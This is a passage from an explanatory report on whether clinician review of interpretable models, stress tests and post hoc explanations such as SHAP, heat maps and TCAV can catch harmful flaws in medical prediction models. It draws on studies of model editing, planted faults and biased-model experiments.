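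The physician also raised the predicted risk for children with very low blood pressure, even though many of those readings were probably measurement errors, reasoning that a false alarm is better than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they might edit in the opposite direction for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger. A hospital that receives an edited model therefore needs to know which kind of error the editor was trying to avoid, as well as what changed.

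Reasonable people can also disagree about an edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try their editing software on a loan repayment model that predicted applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay. Five of the seven thought the pattern made sense. Two of those five removed it anyway, one of them because having no debt shouldn't count against an applicant. Another wanted to ask a finance expert first. One participant worried that the software let anyone add whatever relationship they liked. The software records every change and lets users undo it, which makes a bad edit easier to trace but doesn't prevent it.

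### Do a doctor's objections improve predictions?

The asthma case can't show whether corrections help, because nobody followed up patients under the corrected model. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, came closer to testing this by using data from later patients. They used records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at one American hospital to generate 126 short rules for predicting death. Each rule described a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and reduced consciousness. Fifteen clinicians then judged whether each group's risk was above or below average, without seeing how many had died. They took about 41 minutes on average.

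The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' estimates and by the actual death rates, then investigated the rules where the two rankings differed most. One of these rules led them to a miscoded variable. The database recorded the lowest possible consciousness score for patients with a breathing tube, because staff couldn't assess them. A low score normally means a patient is gravely ill, and 28% of the patients with low scores and no tube died, compared with 19% of the patients with a tube.

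The model and the clinicians also disagreed about a measure of how well the lungs take up oxygen. It was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average value, about 333. Nearly all the patients with missing values had no breathing tube, so the model could use the measure as a sign of whether a patient had one. The clinicians had judged the same values by what they mean for the lungs.

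In other disagreements, the clinicians were wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients in otherwise fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high blood urea and bilirubin. A doctor's surprise is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but not enough to justify changing it.

Gennatas and colleagues then removed rules, starting with the most disputed, and measured the effect. The AUC fell on held-out patients from the original records. But removing the most disputed rules raised the AUC on the same patients after the database's managers had recoded some variables, and on new patients from the following four years. Performance dropped again when the researchers removed too many rules, keeping only the 53 with the closest agreement.

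This is some of the most relevant evidence for the hospital, because changes that lowered the model's score on an ordinary test helped on later patients. Someone who used the original test set to decide how much to trust the clinicians would have ignored them. However, the study covers only one hospital, and the clinicians judged separate rules by a fixed procedure, which is more systematic than asking a doctor to read through a model and approve it.

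### Reading one model to learn about another

Nobody read the pneumonia network, and Caruana and colleagues don't report testing how asthma affected its predictions. They write that it had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern, but Caruana wrote "probably" in later slides. No hospital used the network, so it harmed no patients, and the danger to asthmatics is an inference. A doctor might well have admitted an asthmatic whatever the network predicted.

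A different model trained on the same data revealed the flaw. This makes the example a weaker argument for using interpretable models on patients, since the hospital could train one just to study its records. A doctor would list the suspicious patterns in that model, and engineers would then check the network for each one. If the doctor has already removed an item from the scoring table, the hospital has a specific reason to suspect that the network still relies on that item.

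But a doctor who reads a model will find only some of the misleading patterns a network may have learned. The rules that revealed the asthma pattern contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease, though Caruana believes the network had learned misleading patterns about those too. A more accurate readable model revealed them two decades later. A network can also combine many features in ways that no curve or grid can show.

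Even readable models with similar accuracy can give different impressions of the same data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted additive models with several algorithms. On records of American defendants, one model suggested that race made no difference to the risk of re-arrest, while another showed a strong effect. In the same intensive-care database that Gennatas and colleagues used, two of the algorithms showed a sudden drop in risk at the filled-in oxygen value. A third, which draws smooth curves, blurred the drop and distorted the risks around it. A doctor who read only the smooth curve would have been unlikely to notice that the values were artificial.

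Chang and colleagues also found that models using fewer features can hide problems. A short scoring table is easy to review partly because it leaves out many features. If two features carry similar information, a model with few features may use only one, and the doctor won't see the effect of the other. It may also drop a feature that matters only to a small group, with little loss of overall accuracy.

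### Too many terms to read

Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each. The model had practically the same AUC as boosted trees (0.783 versus 0.784), but it had 4,456 terms. At one minute per term, a doctor would need about 74 hours to read them all once.

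For each of three patients, the researchers showed only the six terms in the model that raised the patient's risk most. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six were drugs whose doses suggested cancer that wasn't responding well to treatment. This gives a doctor a plausible but incomplete account of the prediction. The six contributions add up to about 1.54 on the log-odds scale, while the difference between the average risk of 8.9% and this patient's 93% is about 4.86, so roughly two-thirds of the difference came from terms that the paper doesn't show.

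Caruana and colleagues accept that experts can't carefully examine thousands of terms, and suggest sorting them by importance. They add that usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. Sorting helps experts find terms that affect many people, but a term that matters only to a rare group may rank low. A list of the terms that most raise a patient's predicted risk would also leave out a mistake like the asthma rule, because it lowers the predicted risk.

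## How much is the doctor's check worth?

A doctor's approval of a model, like a negative result from a diagnostic test, is reassuring only if the check usually detects the problem. The problem here is a dangerous flaw, meaning something in the model that would harm patients but doesn't raise its test error.

Suppose 30 of every 100 readable models with a 5% test error hide such a flaw. Suppose also that the doctor wrongly rejects 10% of the 70 sound models, because something in them looks odd to her, and passes the other 63. If she rejects 90% of the flawed models, she passes only 3 of them. She has then passed 66 models, of which 3 are flawed, or 4.5%. The result is much worse if she catches fewer flaws:

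| Flawed models she rejects | Flawed models she passes (of 30) | Sound models she passes (of 70) | Chance that a passed model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 63 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 15 | 63 | 19% |
| 25% | 22.5 | 63 | 26% |
| 10% | 27 | 63 | 30% |

The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

chance of a flaw after a pass = p(1 − c) / ( p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − r) )

Here p is the share of models with a flaw, c is the share of flawed models the doctor rejects (her catch rate), and r is the share of sound models she rejects. Her approval is evidence that a model is sound only if c is larger than r. If both are 10%, her check is no better than rejecting one model in ten at random. The check also achieves less when flaws are rare. If only 5% of models had a flaw, approval by a doctor with a 50% catch rate would lower the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 3%.

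If opaque networks have flaws as often as readable models do, the chance that the hospital's unchecked network has one stays at 30%. A readable model that the doctor approves could therefore be much safer than the network or no safer, depending on what share of flaws she catches. That share is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a real model contains.

### Planted faults

One way around this is to plant the faults. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, did this with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The participants examined a model that used American census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six of them had an additive model and its curves, and five had post hoc explanations of a more complex model. The researchers had put four faults into the data and asked a question about each affected feature:

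| Planted fault | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| For 10% of the high earners, the researchers replaced the real age with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |
| Education appeared twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Weekly working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 |

That is 11 successes in 44 attempts, or 25%, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. With a catch rate of 25%, the doctor's approval in the example would lower the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 26%.

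The study was small. A doctor might spot a medical absurdity more easily than a data scientist spots a duplicated job category, but she would probably be worse at noticing faults in how engineers prepared the data. The 25% is therefore a poor estimate of a doctor's catch rate, though it is a good reason not to assume a rate as high as 90%.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features seemed the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. If we treat "ready for use" as a pass, the catch rate was roughly equal to the rate of false rejections, so a pass was almost no evidence that the model was sound. However, the researchers had altered only the charts, not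 the model.

Some of the survey's results are more encouraging for the hospital. People using the additive model read their charts more accurately than people using post hoc explanations, and they were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong. Participants with more experience and those who read the charts more accurately were also less willing to put the model into use. But fewer than 1 participant in 50 could accurately describe what the scores on a one-feature chart represented, so the hospital should at least make sure that its doctor can.

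### Two doctors and 85 terms

In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) describe how doctors reviewed a model built from their own hospital's records. The model predicted which patients at the University Hospital Münster would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. It had 85 terms, made up of 80 curves for single features and five grids for pairs of features. Two senior physicians, one of whom was responsible for the department's data systems, went through all the terms with the model's developer in four hours, or about three minutes per term.

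The team agreed beforehand to look for four kinds of problem. They found no terms that reproduced unfair differences in care, but 8 that reflected how staff had collected the data, 13 that contradicted medical knowledge, and 17 whose effect nobody could explain. Some terms had more than one problem. In total, the team found problems in 33 terms and removed 18.

Five of the 18 concerned a test of how fast blood clots. From the distribution of the results, the team recognised that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so what the model had learned from the older records would not apply to new patients. A random split of old records can hide this kind of fault.

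The review did little for the model's measured performance. On held-out recent patients, the AUC was 0.681 with the 80 curves alone and 0.680 after the review. A second measure, better suited to rare outcomes, fell slightly. Adding the five grids had lowered the AUC to 0.646, so removing them helped, but the engineers could have seen that from the scores without a doctor. The review may still have protected some patients, since a flaw can endanger a few people without affecting average performance, but we can't tell from the study whether the doctors removed the right terms.

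We can't calculate a catch rate either, because nobody planted faults in the model for the reviewers to find. The reviewers had doubts about the procedure. Most terms had at least a slight problem, so they removed a term only if its problem was clear and affected many patients. This rule could keep a term that is dangerous for people with a rare condition. Hegselmann and colleagues also expected that other reviewers would often have made different choices.

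### Reviewed models on new patients

If clinicians' objections are usually right, acting on them should help most with patients from another place or period. It did in the intensive-care study by Gennatas and colleagues, where removing the most disputed rules improved predictions for later patients. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for children on ventilators. Gennatas also worked on that study, so it is not an independent replication.

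Twenty-five clinicians, including nurses and respiratory therapists, reviewed 46 rules for predicting whether a child would come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. After the researchers acted on the clinicians' objections, the AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.814 on held-out patients from the same unit and rose from 0.791 to 0.799 at a second children's hospital in the same health system. These figures are for the best of several versions, so they probably slightly overstate the method's performance.

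One disputed rule is more informative than the averages. It covered children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were less sedated than most. In the training records, none of these children came off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later, but the clinicians thought such children had one of the best chances of any group. The success rate among new patients was 20% in the first unit and 40% in the second, so the clinicians were right to distrust the 0% rate in the training records.

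Wang, Gu and colleagues (July 2026) provide similar evidence in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. They asked clinicians to review 389 computer-generated rules for an intensive-care alarm, and 180 remained in the final version. The F1 score, which combines the share of emergencies an alarm catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose from 0.52 to 0.56. But the researchers also retrained the system after the review, and they don't report how much of the gain came from each step. The team included employees of Mindray, which makes patient monitors.

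In both studies the gains were small and averaged over all patients. They suggest that clinicians catch some real faults, but they don't show how often clinicians catch the few that would do serious harm.

### How reviewers go wrong

People can find a reason for almost any pattern. One participant in the study by Kaur and colleagues saw the false spike in income at age 38 and responded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another decided that widowed people earn more because they inherit money. The Münster reviewers caught themselves making up explanations without clear evidence and tended to trust the algorithm more when they understood a curve less.

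Medical knowledge may make it easier to find a reason for whatever a model has learned. A doctor can think of frailty if the model treats low body weight as dangerous, or of a healthier heart if it treats low body weight as protective. Either explanation would sound convincing to someone who had already seen what the model learned.

A doctor can also be too suspicious. Suppose she objects to anything that surprises her, and so rejects 40% of sound models instead of 10%, but still catches only half the flawed ones. A model she passes then has a 26% chance of being flawed, instead of 19%. She would also reject true findings, such as the danger of high blood urea, which clinicians underestimated in the study by Gennatas and colleagues.

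Correct weights can look wrong when features overlap. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a linear model of New York apartment prices that gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms. The model also included bedrooms and bathrooms as separate features, and the negative weight adjusted for the overlap. A medical score could similarly give 3 points for high creatinine and −1 for high urea. Most patients with kidney failure have both, so they get 2 points. A doctor who knows that high urea is a bad sign may delete the −1, which would give those patients one point too many.

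Overlap can also hide a real fault. In the census data, the two versions of education split its effect, so each seemed less important than education really was.

The doctor also never sees the features left out of the model. An algorithm chose the 80 curves in the Münster model from 1,423 candidates. Sex, where the patient was admitted from and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure are known risk factors, but none was in the final model. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that the selection may have removed features that would have revealed a misleading pattern.

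### A sensible formula for the wrong thing

A model can also predict the wrong thing. A well-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. *Machine learning in medicine* (Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman, 2021) reports that the algorithm was applied to millions of Americans every year.

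Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the second has trouble getting appointments. Next year's care will cost $10,000 for the first patient and $7,000 for the second. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as less in need of help. Its test error will be zero, because the test also measures costs.

A doctor could read all of such a model without objecting to anything. It might add points for previous hospital stays, long-term medication and chronic illness, which are all reasonable signs that someone needs care. In the pneumonia model, the wrong target produced an odd weight for asthma that a doctor could notice. Here every weight could look sensible, because the fault is in what the total score measures.

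Yoon and colleagues argue that Obermeyer's team would have found the bias much more easily if they could have seen how the algorithm worked. Because it was secret, they had to use large, detailed data sets instead. Seeing the formula might have saved some time, but people can answer the two most useful questions without it: what the algorithm predicts, and how ill patients with equal scores really are.

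### Does reading the model help with a single patient?

The doctor reads the model once, before anyone uses it. Her colleagues then use it on one patient at a time, and they might notice more of its mistakes if they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices. One group worked without a model. The others all had a model with the same predictions for the apartments in the comparison, but some saw its formula and others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two features or eight. The two-feature version added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, so the researchers could easily invent an apartment that the model would price much too high. They gave it one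 bedroom and three bathrooms.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model's mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave similar results.

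The first two experiments also showed something like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement would have been better. When participants priced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model were more accurate than people with one, and those who saw the formula did worse than those who did not. But on ordinary apartments, having a model improved people's estimates, whether or not they could see how it worked.

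Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula did no worse at correcting mistakes. This is only a hint, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first or afterwards. The fourth experiment is better evidence, because the researchers randomly chose half of the 800 people to receive a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes when they got no warning, but it made no significant difference when they did.

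The participants in these experiments were laypeople pricing apartments, so we can't infer from them how often doctors would make the same mistake. Doctors know far more about their patients than the participants knew about property, but they also work under greater pressure. The hospital can still conclude that readability does not automatically help people notice errors. If both models were wrong about the same 100 patients, and doctors corrected 50 of the network's mistakes but only 40 of the readable model's, the readable model would lead to more wrong decisions.

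The researchers could easily see from the formula that it valued extra bathrooms too highly, and they designed their trap around that flaw. They add that this would have been much harder with an opaque model. Seeing the formula therefore helped people find a weakness when they were looking for one, even though it hindered those trying to price an apartment. This supports having a doctor review the model in advance rather than relying on busy colleagues to notice its mistakes.

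Readability is more likely to help with a single patient when the doctor knows a specific fact that is wrong in the model's inputs or missing from them. Suppose a patient scores 2 on the 2HELPS2B seizure table, with one point for a previous seizure. If the neurologist learns that the "seizure" was a faint, she can remove the point, and the estimated risk falls from above 25% to about 12%. She can also see that the table has no item for a drug the patient has just started, and allow for it.

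A sensible-looking table may discourage her from thinking about the patient at all. A colleague's approval could make this worse. Some participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues trusted the software partly because it was popular, and one reasoned that it "must be doing something right". Doctors might similarly trust a model because it was "checked by a doctor", although neither study tested this.

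In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) asked 14 doctors to rate their confidence in an opaque heart-failure network and found that more information sometimes lowered it. These ratings don't show whether the doctors' confidence was justified, so asking doctors whether they trust a model isn't enough to establish how much their check is worth.

### Making the check stronger

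The doctor should write down what she expects before she sees the model, because it is harder to invent a reason for a surprising weight after predicting the opposite. Clinicians did something similar in the study by Digitale and colleagues, where they judged each group of children from a description of the group. For a scoring table, the doctor could first write down what the score ought to predict and which items she expects, which would help her notice any that are missing. She could then get the list of items without the points and note whether each item should raise or lower the risk, and by roughly how much.

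When the doctor objects to a pattern in the model, the hospital should test the objection. If she thinks the pattern comes from the way staff kept the records, engineers can check whether it also appears on another ward or in a later year. The rule about children who had just gone on the ventilator failed a test of this kind, but a surprising pattern that is real could pass.

More reviewers can help if they don't all miss the same things. Suppose two doctors each catch half the flawed models and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones, and the hospital rejects any model that either doctor rejects. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75% of the flawed models and wrongly reject 19% of the sound ones. The chance that a passed model is flawed falls from 19% with one doctor to 12% with two. If they always miss the same flaws and raise the same false alarms, the second doctor adds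 nothing.

Experts may differ more than a hospital expects. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* describes 11 models, each trained on the judgements of a different intensive-care expert. On new patients, agreement between the models averaged 0.255, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Those experts were judging patients, not reviewing models, but the result is still a reason to use more than one reviewer. The reviewers should write their comments separately before discussing them, and at least one should know how the hospital collects its data, as one of the Münster physicians did.

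The hospital can also estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors, as Kaur and colleagues did. An engineer could prepare several copies of the scoring table and put one mistake into some of them, such as a reversed sign or a point for having a portable X-ray. The reviewers would not know which copies were faulty. Their responses to the unaltered copies would show how often they object to a sound model.

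A small trial gives only a rough answer. If the reviewers caught 8 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would be about 44% to 97%. With the other numbers from the original example, the chance that a model has a flaw after the reviewers approve it could be from about 1% to 21%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. But if the reviewers caught only 2 of 10, the hospital would know not to rely much on their approval.

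Finally, the hospital needs a record of the review, including the reasons for each change. The editing software that Wang and colleagues built for additive models has a place for these reasons, and it requires the editor to examine and confirm every change before saving the model. It also shows which patients a change affects. An edit meant for very old patients, for example, will affect more women than men, because women live longer. The record should also include problems that reviewers noticed but decided to leave, like those in 15 of the Münster terms, so that the people who monitor the model in use know where to look first.

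## Can an opaque network be checked without being readable?

Nobody has checked the hospital's network, but engineers could do so without anyone being able to read it. They can run it on any patients they choose and look at its predictions. The pneumonia team could have done this in the 1990s. For every patient with asthma, they could have changed "asthma: yes" to "asthma: no", left the rest of the record alone, and run the network on both versions. If the predicted risk of death usually rose after the change, the network had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, as the rules had.

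This would have been a stress test, an evaluation on patients or altered inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. D'Amour and colleagues treat such a test as a check on a contract, an explicit statement about the model's behaviour that a result could prove false. For example, "Having asthma must not lower the predicted risk" is a contract, but "The network should be safe for asthmatics" is too vague to be one because it doesn't specify what would count as a failure.

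### Three kinds of stress test

The simplest stress test splits the test patients into groups and counts the errors in each. In the earlier example of collapsed lungs, splitting patients by whether they had a chest tube would show a sensitivity of 84% with a tube and 40% without one. This needs no new patients, but the groups may be small. With 40 patients who had no tube, the margin of error is wide, and reducing it to 5 points either way would take about 370 such patients. If they were as rare as in the test set, the hospital would have to search the records of more than 18,000 people to find that many.

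Another kind of check measures performance under changed conditions, such as photographs from a camera that wasn't used for the training images. Engineers can collect new images, as D'Amour and colleagues did for the eye disease network, or imitate a change by blurring the old ones or lowering their contrast. Imitation is cheaper, but the results for one change may not hold for another. When D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ordinary photographs, varying only the random seed, the networks that did best on one kind of damaged picture were not reliably better on other kinds. A hospital about to replace its cameras therefore needs to test the network on images from the new ones.

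The asthma test is a third kind of test, which compares versions of the same input that differ in one respect. Engineers don't need to know the correct diagnosis, because they only compare the network's outputs with each other. Suppose they erase the word "portable" from 300 chest X-rays and the network's label never changes. They can then be 95% confident that erasing the word would change the label for no more than about 1% of such X-rays.

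But the network might still recognise a portable X-ray from the rest of the image, just as the network in the study by Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from many regions. The asthma test has the same weakness, since wheezing and chronic lung disease would remain in the altered records. A better test would compare two X-rays of the same patient on the same day, one from each machine. Few patients have both, and taking a second X-ray only to test the network would expose the patient to extra radiation.

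If the network fails a test, engineers have to change the inputs or the training data and retrain it, because a doctor can't correct it by setting one weight to zero. They must then repeat the other tests, since the retrained network may behave differently under stress. A test result applies only to the trained network that was tested, so a manufacturer's update may make the result out of date.

The larger problem is that someone has to think of each test. The pneumonia team would have tested asthma because they had already seen it in the rules, but nobody had a reason to test chest pain. Post hoc explanations are supposed to solve this by showing what the network uses without anyone having to guess.

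### How heat maps and feature scores are made

According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026), most clinical AI that comes with explanations uses post hoc methods. For images, these are usually heat maps. The simplest version uses the gradient. For each pixel, a computer calculates how much the network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. If f is the output and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's importance is

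|∂f/∂xᵢ|

The map colours the pixels with the largest values most strongly. Other methods are designed to make the map less noisy. SmoothGrad averages the maps for several copies of the image, each with random specks added, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one.

A heat map shows where the network is sensitive, but not what it has detected there. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the network may be responding to the shadow of pneumonia or to the texture that a portable machine leaves in its images. A radiologist who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume that the network has detected it. If the network is responding to a property of the whole image, such as its contrast, the map has no single location to highlight.

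For tables of patient data, two common methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payment among people who earned it together. Suppose a network uses two facts about a patient, that he has a fever and that his X-ray came from a portable machine:

| Facts given to the network | Predicted risk of pneumonia |
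|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Fever only | 16% |
| Portable X-ray only | 30% |
| Both | 40% |

The fever adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 8 points. The portable X-ray adds 20 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its value is 22. The two values add up to 30 points, the difference between this patient's risk and the starting risk. With 20 features there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so software usually estimates the average or uses a shortcut.

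A network can't normally run with a feature missing. A common solution is to fill in values from other patients and average the predictions. This can create patients who don't exist, such as an 80-year-old man with the weight of a newborn, and the network's predictions for them may be meaningless.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the predictions, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the real record. The weights in this sum are the explanation, and they describe the network's behavior only for records similar to this patient's. They may change if the engineers choose a different way of altering the record or a different definition of "close".

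In this example, SHAP would expose the shortcut, because "portable X-ray" is a column in the table. Selbæk and Hammer tested how much such explanations reveal by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from the explanations alone. SHAP did best on 13 real data sets, whose features were related to one another. On artificial data with unrelated features, it did slightly worse than plotting the model's average prediction at each value of a feature. Medical measurements are usually related, which favours SHAP. But the hospital would have trouble confirming that an explanation was good, because some widely used quality measures gave a better score to an explanation the researchers had deliberately damaged than to the original.

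Even a perfect explanation of the network may mislead a doctor about the disease. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may mistake the associations in an explanation for causes. If SHAP correctly showed that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk by 3 points, a doctor who didn't know the history of the pneumonia records might conclude that the patient was safer at home.

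### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

To find out, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. To create a known shortcut, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background instead. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

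To confirm that each faulty network used its shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the shortcut. In a normal network, fewer than 10% moved. This paired-input test identified the faulty networks easily because the researchers knew what to add.

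Adebayo and colleagues then made heat maps with four methods and measured how similar the maps were, on a scale where values above 0.75 mean high similarity and values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity. The results for the tag on the hand X-rays were as follows:

| Maps compared | Similarity (range over four methods) |
|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and a map highlighting only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
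| Faulty and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map highlighting only the tag | 0.46–0.61 |

The first row shows that a heat map can reveal a visible shortcut if someone looks at an image that contains it. The test in the second row simulates a reviewer who has only untagged images. With three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was below 0.4, so the maps differed. But a hospital with one network has no normal version to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag.

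In the last row, the maps partly highlighted the tag even when the network wasn't using it, so a reviewer might reject a sound network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

They also asked 200 people to rate networks for recognising dog breeds, from 1 (definitely don't use it) to 5 (definitely use it). About half of the participants had trained a model before. For faulty networks, the median ratings were:

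| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| The training images that most influenced the prediction | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who knew about possible shortcuts and saw the concept scores rejected the faulty networks. Among people who had not been warned, seeing the influential training images also lowered the median for normal networks from 4 to 3, so some of the hesitation did not come from finding a fault. A radiologist might notice a strange tag on an X-ray sooner than these participants noticed one on a picture of a dog, but she would probably also have difficulty noticing blur.

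The question isn't settled. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) evaluates explanations differently and concludes that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It would be useful to know whether this holds for the hospital, which has only one network and no warning of a shortcut.

### Looking for concepts inside a network

The concept scores came from a method called TCAV, which examines the network's internal calculation. Suppose a radiologist wants to know whether a network uses hospital tags:

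1. She collects some images with tags and some without.
2. Engineers run the network on them and record the numbers that one of its middle layers produces for each image.
3. They find the boundary that best separates the two sets of numbers. The direction across this boundary represents the concept "tag".
4. For the images in a class, such as children before puberty, they calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for the class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would.

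In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes and raised fewer false alarms than heat maps, but it missed the blur. It also works only for concepts that researchers list beforehand. When the team tested only the ordinary medical concepts, the faulty and normal networks' scores were not detectably different.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such a list. It is a second network that engineers train to rewrite the first network's internal numbers as a combination of many possible features, with only a few active for any one image. A radiologist could look at the images that activate a feature most strongly, notice that they all came from portable machines, and in principle find a shortcut that nobody had suspected. But there may be thousands of features, some with no clear meaning, and she may not recognise what a group of images has in common. If she did find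 a possible shortcut, she would still need a paired-input test to confirm that the feature affected the diagnosis.

### Do explanations protect patients from a biased network?

A doctor who uses the network every day may also see an explanation with each prediction, and might notice when the explanation looks wrong. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue against relying on this. They argue that, for an individual patient, current explanation methods are unlikely to justify clinicians' trust, make the decision transparent or reduce bias, and they recommend validating the network thoroughly instead. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also cautions against requiring black-box medical systems to come with explanations, because for now these would have to be post hoc.

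Heat maps can still reveal when a network relies on the wrong part of an image. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British research group CHAI, describes a network that correctly identified a brain tumour in a scan, but a heat map showed that it had used the patient's eyeball rather than the tumour. Because this flaw is common, engineers now often remove eyes and skulls from brain images before training. However, this example involves engineers examining a network, while Ghassemi and colleagues are mainly concerned with doctors making decisions about patients. The error was also easy to recognise because the eyeball is visible, separate from the tumour and obviously irrelevant.

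*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help doctors. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without a model's predictions and six with them. In three of the six, the predictions were systematically biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see image-based explanations.

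| Help given | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and explanations made little difference. Explaining the biased predictions helped by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations might have prevented more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. The explanations often contained visible clues that the model was biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

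These were written cases, and clinicians may take more care when a real patient could be harmed. The study also didn't test a readable model, so we can't tell whether one would have protected clinicians better. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's formula were no better at correcting its mistakes than people who couldn't. The hospital would do better to look for bias before using either model than to expect doctors to notice it in one patient's heat map.

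### Replacing the network with a readable copy

Engineers can also use the network to build a readable model and then deploy that model. Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues tried this in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (September 2026), to predict which heart transplant patients would die within a year. A nomogram is a chart that gives points for each fact about a patient and converts the total into a risk.

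Their method first separates the network's predictions into curves for single features and grids for pairs of features. To draw the curve for kidney function, for instance, it varies kidney function and averages the network's output over the values of the other features in the data. It then uses patients' actual outcomes to select the useful curves and grids and set the weight of each. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a published scoring table whose rules they already knew, and the curves changed at the correct thresholds for bilirubin and kidney function.

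The researchers translated a neural network and four other models into nomograms. They built the nomograms from data on 32,543 patients who had transplants between 2000 and 2016, and tested them on 9,255 patients from 2020 to 2022. The test was demanding because the later patients were much sicker, with 55.1% in intensive care before the transplant, up from 29.5%. Each nomogram's AUC was between 0.003 lower and 0.011 higher than that of the original model.

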